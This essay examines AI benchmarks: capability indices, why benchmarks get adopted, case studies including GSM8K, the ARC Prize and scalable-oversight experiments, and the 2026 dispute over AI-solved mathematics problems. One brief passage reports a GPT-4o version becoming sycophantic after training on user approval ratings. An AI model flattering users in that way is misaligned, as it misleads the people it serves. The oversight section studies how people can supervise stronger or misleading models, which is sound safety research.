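If these models came out a year apart, progress would be steady on the first scale and exponential on the second. No benchmark result could show which scale is right. The same problem arises with METR's time horizon. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

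The logistic formula makes C the natural choice only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and slope. There is no strong reason why a rise from 27% to 50% should mean the same thing on a vision test as on a coding test. Even if the curves did match, equal steps in C would only multiply the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by the same factor, and need not be equal steps in usefulness or in the ability to do research.

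This objection does not affect the order of the models, because stretching a scale never changes which of two values is larger, nor does it affect predictions of benchmark scores. But it does undermine claims that one advance was twice as large as another, unless the scale is specified.

Smoothly rescaling C could explain a gradual acceleration, but not a sharp break in April 2024. Replacing C with any smooth function f(C) multiplies the slope of the trend at each moment by f′(C). C is the same just before and just after a break, so both slopes are multiplied by the same number and their ratio stays at 1.95.

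A change in the tests could still produce a false break. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in or after April 2024, and many of them test programming, mathematics or long sequences of steps, which reasoning models are particularly good at. What the index measures as "capability" may therefore have shifted towards the strengths of these models just as they appeared. METR's time horizon is only a partial check, because its scale also moves from very short tasks to longer ones with several steps. Refitting the index without the newer benchmarks to see whether the break remains would be a better check, though many of the older ones are too close to saturation to help much.

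### Uneven ability behind one number

If model A has a higher C than model B, the formula predicts that A will do better on every benchmark. Real models break this rule. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these values for two of them:

| | General index | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

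Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, meaning it did as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general index of 170. For a company that needs a model for programming, the general ranking either favors the wrong model or doesn't distinguish between the two. Differences of two or three points may be within the uncertainty, since the 90% interval for a typical leading model can be several points wide. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, Gemini 3 Pro has a value of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

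The differences between predicted and actual scores vary by model family. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a visual test, while several Gemini models did the reverse. They also note that splitting a benchmark into two similar ones doubles its weight. Adding more coding tests therefore moves the general index towards coding ability, which is partly the same problem that the plain average has.

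One dimension fails more clearly when people are on the scale too. Most people solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI puzzles but do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore gives each person or model four abilities:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D)

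The term g is the score from guessing, and the weights a₁ to a₄ measure how much the benchmark depends on each ability. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. In the summer of 2026, the leading models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists on agentic tasks, and behind human experts on puzzles.

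This version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single dimension did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, which is very few for estimating four abilities. Repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, for instance that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, so the forecasts of when models will overtake them shifted by months or years. People appear to lead on the older question-answering tests, but nobody had given current leading models the tests that best define this ability.

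A single number is still a reasonable way to track the overall level of models over several years, when the differences between models are much larger than the unevenness in each model's abilities across fields. Someone choosing between two current models should use an index for the relevant field or, better, a test of the work the model will do.

### Is there one ability behind the scores?

If a single measure fits the results of many tests well, that does not show that models have a general ability in any deeper sense. Large models tend to do better than small ones at nearly everything, and this alone makes scores on unrelated tests rise together. Suppose a mathematics score is the sum of a size effect and a mathematical skill, and a reading score is the sum of the same size effect and a reading skill. The size effect has variance 4, each skill has variance 1, and all three are independent.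 The correlation between the two scores is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 across all models, but zero among models of the same size.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a "structured capabilities model" to separate a language model's size from its abilities. It compares this approach with factor analysis, the usual way of looking for common abilities behind test scores, and with scaling laws fitted to existing models' benchmark results. Separating size from abilities matters most for explaining why a model does well or predicting its results on a new kind of test. It matters less for ranking models, since a user benefits from a high score whether it comes from size or from something else. The method would be difficult to apply to the leading commercial models because developers rarely publish their sizes.

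Dhar and colleagues propose dropping the idea of an underlying intelligence and measuring generality instead. They point out that models rank differently on ARC-AGI than in users' votes. They first define generality as a model's expected performance over the whole range of tasks. This definition doesn't assume a hidden trait, but it requires a list of tasks and a weight for each, which evaluators seldom have.

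They also recognise that an average is not enough. One model may fail only trivial tasks and another only the hardest, and both can have the same average. They therefore look at the success rate ψ(h) at each level of difficulty h, and define generality as 1/S, where

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. Scattered successes increase S and lower the generality. But so does greater ability. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond has S² = 2³/12 = 0.67 and a generality of 1.22. One that solves everything up to difficulty 4 has S² = 4³/12 = 5.33 and a generality of only 0.43, although it can do everything the first model can and more. The formula can thus supplement a measure of capability, but can't replace one. It also needs a difficulty for every task, which is one of the things item response theory estimates.

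Their objection does rule out treating a high index value as proof of intelligence or a guarantee of good work. According to the summary of Hong's test in Epoch AI's *Publications*, the six models that fell short of Epoch's standard for employees included the two at the top of Epoch's own index.

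## How does a new evaluation start new research?

A new benchmark can give researchers a new problem to work on by exposing a failure that earlier tests missed. An index of existing benchmarks doesn't do this, though it can show how fast models are improving. The new benchmark gives separate teams the same target, and anyone with a new method can show how far it raises the score. If the rise is large, others copy the method and try to improve on it. Wei calls good evaluations the "objective function for AI researchers", the quantity they try to maximise.

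A benchmark can also supply training material. *Benchmarks Are Memes* (Duffy, 2025) gives the example of a task that a model solves only 10% of the time. Developers can train the next model on the successful attempts, and it may then solve the task 90% of the time.

Research goals can also lead to new evaluations. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on the history of testing, points out that benchmarks reflect the training goals of their era. Developers who have already decided to work on mathematics will want a mathematics test. When a benchmark and a method become popular together, it helps to ask whether the method existed earlier and whether older tests would have shown the same gain.

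### What makes researchers adopt a benchmark

Wei, writing in 2024, counts an evaluation as successful if breakthrough papers use it and the community trusts it. For each of his examples he can name a well-known paper that claimed a victory, such as BERT on GLUE or Minerva on MATH. A good score must also mean something that people easily understand, like solving grade-school mathematics problems. He finds that most unsuccessful benchmarks have at least one of seven faults:

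| Fault | Wei's example or reason |
|---|---|
| Too few items | Scores fluctuate during training, and researchers dislike using the test |
| Mistakes in the answer key | He gave up Natural Questions once GPT-4's "errors" were more often errors in the key |
| Too complicated | The first version of HELM |
| Too much work to run | BIG-Bench |
| No meaningful task | Recommending films or closing brackets correctly |
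| Faulty grading | A researcher who finds a wrongly graded answer may drop the test at once |
| Saturates too quickly | GLUE and SuperGLUE |

In his experience, quality alone is not enough to get a benchmark used. He offers to run his benchmarks on other people's models, because they will promote a test on which their model does well. He also advises getting managers to care about a benchmark, since their staff will then use it. But a benchmark's subject limits its audience. His benchmark of microscope images of tissue got only 40 citations, nearly all from specialists.

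Part of this is circular, because Wei counts a benchmark as successful only when breakthrough papers use it. He also starts from the tests that people remember, and others may have had none of the seven faults and still gone unnoticed.

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside drafted in 2022, gives much the same advice and explains why so few benchmarks catch on. The requirements combine multiplicatively, so failing one can cancel out success on all the others. With eight requirements and an independent 80% chance of meeting each, a benchmark has a 17% chance of meeting them all. Researchers also prefer tests that others already use, so popular benchmarks tend to become more popular.

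Hendrycks and Woodside want a test to detect an improvement of one percentage point, which they say usually takes at least a few thousand items. For a typical pair of models scoring about 80%, it takes about 6,100 items. They also advise benchmark makers to make tests on which models score low at first, to leave out whatever models can already do, and to include a simple method and a better one in the first paper so that readers can see that progress is possible.

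Some of this advice has aged badly. The guide recommends designing benchmarks that never need updating, so that scores stay comparable over time, but the Center later helped build Humanity's Last Exam, which has needed revision.

### One number or many

Like Wei, Hendrycks and Woodside prefer a single-number metric, and they call refusing to average over subcategories "a very bad idea". People can't keep a dozen slightly different numbers in mind, and researchers with limited space in a paper will report one figure rather than eight.

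Liang and colleagues sensibly gave HELM seven metrics. If a benchmark reports only accuracy, developers have little reason to care whether a model is also fair, efficient or robust to typos, and the benchmark doesn't show when one of these gets worse as accuracy improves. Averaging the metrics into one score would not fix this, because an average needs weights, and someone who runs a children's homework site would weigh toxicity and accuracy quite differently from someone who summarises court records.

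HELM also ranked models by a single number, the mean win rate. This has its own flaw, because adding other models can reverse the order of two models whose results haven't changed. Suppose model A beats model B on two scenarios out of three. With only these two models, A has a win rate of 67% and B 33%. Then suppose we add two weaker models that lose to both A and B on the first two scenarios, but beat A on the third, where B still comes first. A wins all its comparisons on two scenarios and none on the third, so its win rate is still 67%. B wins two thirds of its comparisons on the first two scenarios and all of them on the third, so its win rate rises to 78% and it now ranks first.

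Wei is probably right that researchers will use benchmarks that give a single number, but that number isn't necessarily a better description of a model. Benchmark makers can get most of the advantages of both approaches by publishing a headline score alongside the separate results, as GLUE did with its average, nine task scores and diagnostic set, though the separate results only help if readers look at them.

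### GSM8K and chain-of-thought prompting

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K in October 2021. Its problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, but language models did badly on them. GPT-3 solved about 33% of the test problems after training on the practice problems. The researchers raised this to 55% by having it write 100 solutions to each test problem and training a second model to pick the one most likely to be right.

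In January 2022, Wei and other researchers at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They put eight solved problems in the prompt and wrote out the steps of each solution, not just the answer. In one example, someone has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3, and the written solution is that two cans of 3 make 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes out steps for the new problem too. Google's largest model, PaLM, scored 17.9% on GSM8K with examples that gave only the answers and 56.9% with written steps, without any further training. On 1,319 test problems, that gain is more than 20 standard errors.

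Older tests would have hidden much of this gain. On one-step arithmetic problems, writing out the steps helped little or even lowered the score. It also helped only very large models, with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. GSM8K was hard enough to show the gain but easy enough for the best models to make progress, and anyone could understand what the new score meant.

Other researchers built on the result within months. One group had PaLM write many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, which raised its score to 74%. Another found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a GPT-3 model's score from 10.4% to 40.7% without any solved examples. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make long written reasoning far more effective in o1, released in September 2024. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), describes reinforcement learning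 on problems with checkable answers as the major new stage of training in 2025.

Chain-of-thought prompting would very likely have appeared without GSM8K. Two months before Wei's paper, Nye and colleagues had shown that models do better at long addition and at predicting what a program will do if they write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". GSM8K's answer key also includes the steps of each solution. Karpathy reports that models trained with checkable rewards spontaneously learn to break problems into intermediate calculations, so developers would probably have discovered written reasoning that way. But that training requires many problems with known answers, and GSM8K was one source of them. GSM8K's main effect was probably to make chain-of-thought prompting convincing sooner and to draw attention to problems with several steps.

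### The ARC Prize and training at test time

Language models were still doing badly on the first ARC puzzles in June 2024. That month, François Chollet, who invented the puzzles, and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a competition with more than a million dollars in prize money. Teams submitted programs that had to solve 100 secret puzzles with limited computing power and no internet access, and they had to publish their code to win. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% by the end of the year.

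The leading teams used test-time training. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training is over, and it has to work out a new puzzle from the examples in the prompt. In test-time training, the program makes a small training set from the puzzle itself and adjusts the model before it answers. Suppose a puzzle shows three solved pairs of grids:

1. The program hides the output of one pair and keeps the other two pairs as examples. Doing this for each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles.
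2. It rotates and reflects each practice puzzle in all eight possible ways, which gives 24. Swapping colours gives many more.
3. It trains the model briefly on these practice puzzles, usually by adjusting a small set of added parameters.
4. The model solves the real puzzle, and the program discards the adjustments before the next one.

Akyürek and colleagues tried test-time training in November 2024 with a model of 8 billion parameters. The model solved 53% of the public evaluation puzzles, and test-time training raised accuracy up to sixfold compared with the same kind of model without it.

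With 100 puzzles, a score of 55.5% has a standard error of 5 points. The year's gain of 22.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about 3.3 times the standard error of the difference even if the two scores are independent. The team with 55.5% declined to publish its code, and the prize went to a team with 53.5%. That 2-point gap is smaller than the standard error of either score, so the order of the leading teams is much less certain than the year's gain.

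Test-time training was older than the competition. Sun and colleagues had proposed it for image recognition by 2020, and a member of the team that scored 55.5% was already using it on ARC in 2023. The puzzles therefore seem to have mattered more than the prize money. They suited the method unusually well because each one follows its own rule, gives only a few examples, and stays valid when rotated. The prize probably added speed and openness, since several teams published working versions within weeks of each other.

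The highest scores on ARC puzzles came from reasoning at length, a method that grew out of work on mathematics and code, rather than from test-time training. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 used this method, with its parameters fixed, to score 75.7% on a secret set of the first version. The competition made test-time training popular among small teams, and the 2025 winners used it to score 24% on the harder second version with very little computing power. By November 2026, a general-purpose model had scored 95.8% on that version.

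### Measuring the supervision of stronger models

AI safety researchers had long asked how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. In 2018, for example, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having models debate each other. But researchers had no agreed way to tell whether such a proposal worked, because if a model is better than every available person, nobody can check whether the supervisors reached the right answer.

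Cotra suggested a way around this in 2021. Researchers can choose a task that a model does better than its supervisors but worse than experts. The experts take part only at the end, to check the results. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., Anthropic, 2022) tested whether people could answer hard questions better with help from an unreliable model. Participants answered hard MMLU questions outside their own knowledge, and questions about long passages that they had no time to read properly. They could chat with a language model that was often wrong, so they had to decide when to believe it. On MMLU, participants scored about 57% alone, the model about 66% alone, and participants with the model about 75%. If experts would score 90%, as MMLU's creators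 estimated, chatting with the model closed a little over half of the gap between participants and experts.

Bowman and colleagues described plain conversation with the model as a trivial baseline for other methods to beat. The model also wasn't trying to mislead anyone, and a model that was would be harder to supervise. The experiment mainly showed that researchers could score methods of supervision and compare them.

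In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people judge answers to questions about stories they could not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two debaters argue for opposite answers, and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and found that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. At OpenAI, Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisors with small models, trained a stronger model on the small models' faulty labels, and measured how much of its ability the stronger model kept.

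Such experiments also need questions that experts can answer and others can't, even with a search engine. Rein and colleagues wrote GPQA partly for this purpose in 2023. Experts scored 65% on it, while skilled people from other fields scored 34% after more than half an hour per question with web access. Developers adopted it as an ordinary test of scientific knowledge instead, and models have since saturated its Diamond subset. Sandwiching no longer works with a test on which models beat the experts, so this research needs harder questions about as often as capability testing does.

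This direction would probably have emerged anyway, perhaps a year or two later. The theory and the experimental design both predated the 2022 experiment, and OpenAI was already testing that year whether model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Unlike GSM8K, the 2022 experiment didn't become a shared benchmark with a leaderboard. Later groups reused its design but chose their own questions, models and judges, which makes their percentages hard to compare.

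### Yao's argument for defining problems

In the first two cases, a hard test already existed and researchers found a new method for it. In the 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, who worked on SWE-bench and was then at OpenAI, argues that this pattern is ending. He writes that reinforcement learning finally works and generalises, so deciding what to train AI to do, and how to measure it, now matters more than how to train it. Until then, methods had received most of the recognition. By his count, the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, had over 160,000 citations, while the report on its main benchmark had about 1,300.

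Yao's reason is that developers now have a general recipe: pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, scale it up, and use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason and act. A researcher might spend months on a special method that improves one task by 5%, and then the next general model might improve it by 30% without being designed for that task. Models were beating most people on exams, yet the economy had changed little. He calls this the utility problem and blames tests that differ from real work in basic ways.

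One difference between tests and real use is that most tests run without people. A model receives a task, works alone, and gets a score at the end. In customer service, the customer and the agent ask each other questions along the way. Chatbot Arena brings in real users, and τ-bench has a language model play the customer.

Testers also treat tasks as independent. The argument, as reproduced on CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers, is that a test with 500 tasks runs each one separately and averages the results, whereas a Google engineer gets better at fixing the company's code as it becomes familiar. Yao says that academic researchers lack the benchmarks to show why a model needs long-term memory.

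Suppose one agent solves 60% of the tasks in a software project from beginning to end. Another solves 40% at first, but learns from each task and improves steadily until it solves 90%. The second agent averages 65% over the whole project, so it is the better choice. But a test that wipes the agents' memory before each task would give it a score of 40%, well below the first. Testing tasks in sequence would correct this, but one early misunderstanding can spoil all the tasks that follow. This means 100 connected tasks provide less information than 100 separate ones, and a tester needs many projects to get a small standard error.

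Events since 2025 fit part of Yao's argument. The rapid rise of scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that developers can now make fast progress on almost any test with a clear score. New methods may still matter, because companies publish little about how they achieved such gains. But benchmark makers now have a harder job, because a test that the usual recipe solves within months may lead to a better model without leading to new research. Yao accepts this and says researchers should look for setups in which the recipe fails.

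### Questions to build tests around

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI starts from the questions he wants answered rather than from particular tasks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists them with examples of existing tests or evidence:

| Question | Test or evidence |
|---|---|
| Can AI do a whole job? | Remote Labor Index; Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent runs |
| Is AI improving where it could soon have a large economic effect? | Tests of hacking and computer use; repairing factory machines would be another |
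| Is the gap between leading and trailing models the same in every field? | Comparisons of open and closed models beyond coding |
| Why do benchmark scores rise together? | The Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Can AI do AI research? | Tests exist for parts of it, but realistic ones are expensive |
| Can AI learn from repeated attempts? | EBR-bench, a long board game that a model plays many times |
| How much does longer thinking help? | Experiments mostly show logarithmic gains at best |
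| Does reinforcement learning carry over to unfamiliar tasks? | Puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret |
| Can AI have new ideas? | FrontierMath: Open Problems |

EBR-bench comes close to the test of memory that Yao asked for. Models play the game reasonably well from the start, but have improved little or not at all by playing it again. The benchmark measures a clear failure, much as GSM8K did in 2021, though no method has yet produced a large gain on it. Burnham expects models to learn mostly by managing the text in their context window, not by changing their parameters as in test-time training.

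To answer the question about longer thinking, researchers need to plot scores against the amount of computing used. If every tenfold increase in computing adds five percentage points, going from 50% to 80% takes a million times as much computing. A benchmark that fixes the amount of computing would report only the 50%. Burnham adds that nobody knows the best way to use the extra computing, so a flat curve may only show that the tester chose a poor method.

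### What shared targets leave out

Researchers who work on a few popular benchmarks can compare results easily, but they all miss what those benchmarks don't measure. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch et al., 2021) traced how machine-learning papers used datasets. Within most kinds of task, research had become concentrated on fewer datasets over time, and datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. The study predates most current benchmarks, but the self-reinforcing popularity that Hendrycks and Woodside describe persists.

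Work that is hard to score attracts less attention. Hendrycks and Woodside advise against using human graders at all, because they are expensive and because relying on them suggests that the researcher has no clear idea of good performance. This is sensible advice for getting a benchmark adopted, but if every benchmark followed it, they would exclude legal briefs, designs and most other work that people judge by reading it. Specialised subjects also attract less attention, as Wei's histopathology benchmark shows.

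Replacing careful judgement with a signal that is easy to collect has its own risks. Duffy describes how a version of GPT-4o became too agreeable in 2025. OpenAI had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several reward signals, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

In September 2026, the dispute over benchmarks spread to mathematics. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao also posted on his blog (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but call the companies' push to solve them as a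 benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics".

According to the declaration, mathematicians used famous problems as landmarks because solving one was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the proof, discussing it in talks, and turning it into something a student could learn. An AI company can now get the solution without any of that. The declaration warns that if companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, the ideas may never become part of mathematics. It also objects to rushed announcements that leave no time to credit earlier work.

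Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Terence Tao, one of the 25, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Tao is also concerned about the supply of good open problems. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he compares them to a non-renewable resource that companies are mining. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a large AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. A benchmark that made researchers more secretive would hinder new research, even if it led to many solved problems.

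On 21 September, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. It said it would work with a group of nine mathematicians on how to review and announce such results. One member, Hairer (2026), explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI's response to the declaration led to the group's creation, but that its members take no money from AI companies and are free to criticise them.

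AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), based on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. AGMAI also wants companies that publish results to disclose the model, the prompts, the computing cost and the failures, according to 吕 (2026) in *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI*.

OpenAI released its manuscripts on 6 October. 吕 reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that the release covered 372 groups of results, some with proofs that a computer can check. Dana Moshkovitz, a theoretical computer scientist, found baffling constructions and unclear steps in the papers on her own subject. The Association for Human Mathematics, founded that September, said that publishing over 700 files at once was a demonstration of power, not scholarship, and urged mathematicians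 to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026).

### Replies to the declaration

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the declaration. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, objects to the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He thinks the field has benefited both from mathematicians who mainly want understanding and solve problems to reach it, and from those who mainly want to solve problems and need understanding to do it. His reply does not remove the declaration's practical worry, since people who love solving problems also lose something if a company solves them first.

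In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, economist Joshua Gans (2026) points out that mathematicians set this benchmark themselves, offering a million dollars for each solution and never excluding computers. He adds that nobody wrote such a letter when Grigori Perelman, working alone, solved one of the prize problems in 2002. The comparison is a weaker answer to the declaration's complaint about speed, because mathematicians had years to study Perelman's proof before they had to deal with another of that importance. Gans also writes that nobody complained before a solution arrived, but Howlett reports that mathematicians were already forming the Association for Human Mathematics before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

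Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two quite different objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and some human proofs are too long for any one person to understand in full. If celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, he considers that a discovery in itself. His argument works better for results that people want to use than for problems they valued mainly for the ideas needed to solve them.

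Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but blames universities for rewarding results. Departments were counting papers and citations long before AI companies adopted a scoring rule, and postdocs depend on their publication lists. He finds it strange to build such a system over decades and then blame machines for being good at it.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed this point at a meeting at Harvard in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that the relative value of different kinds of mathematical work is changing quickly and that academic incentives must change with it. It recommends that departments start with how they review and hire people, and that contributions to large shared projects receive credit.
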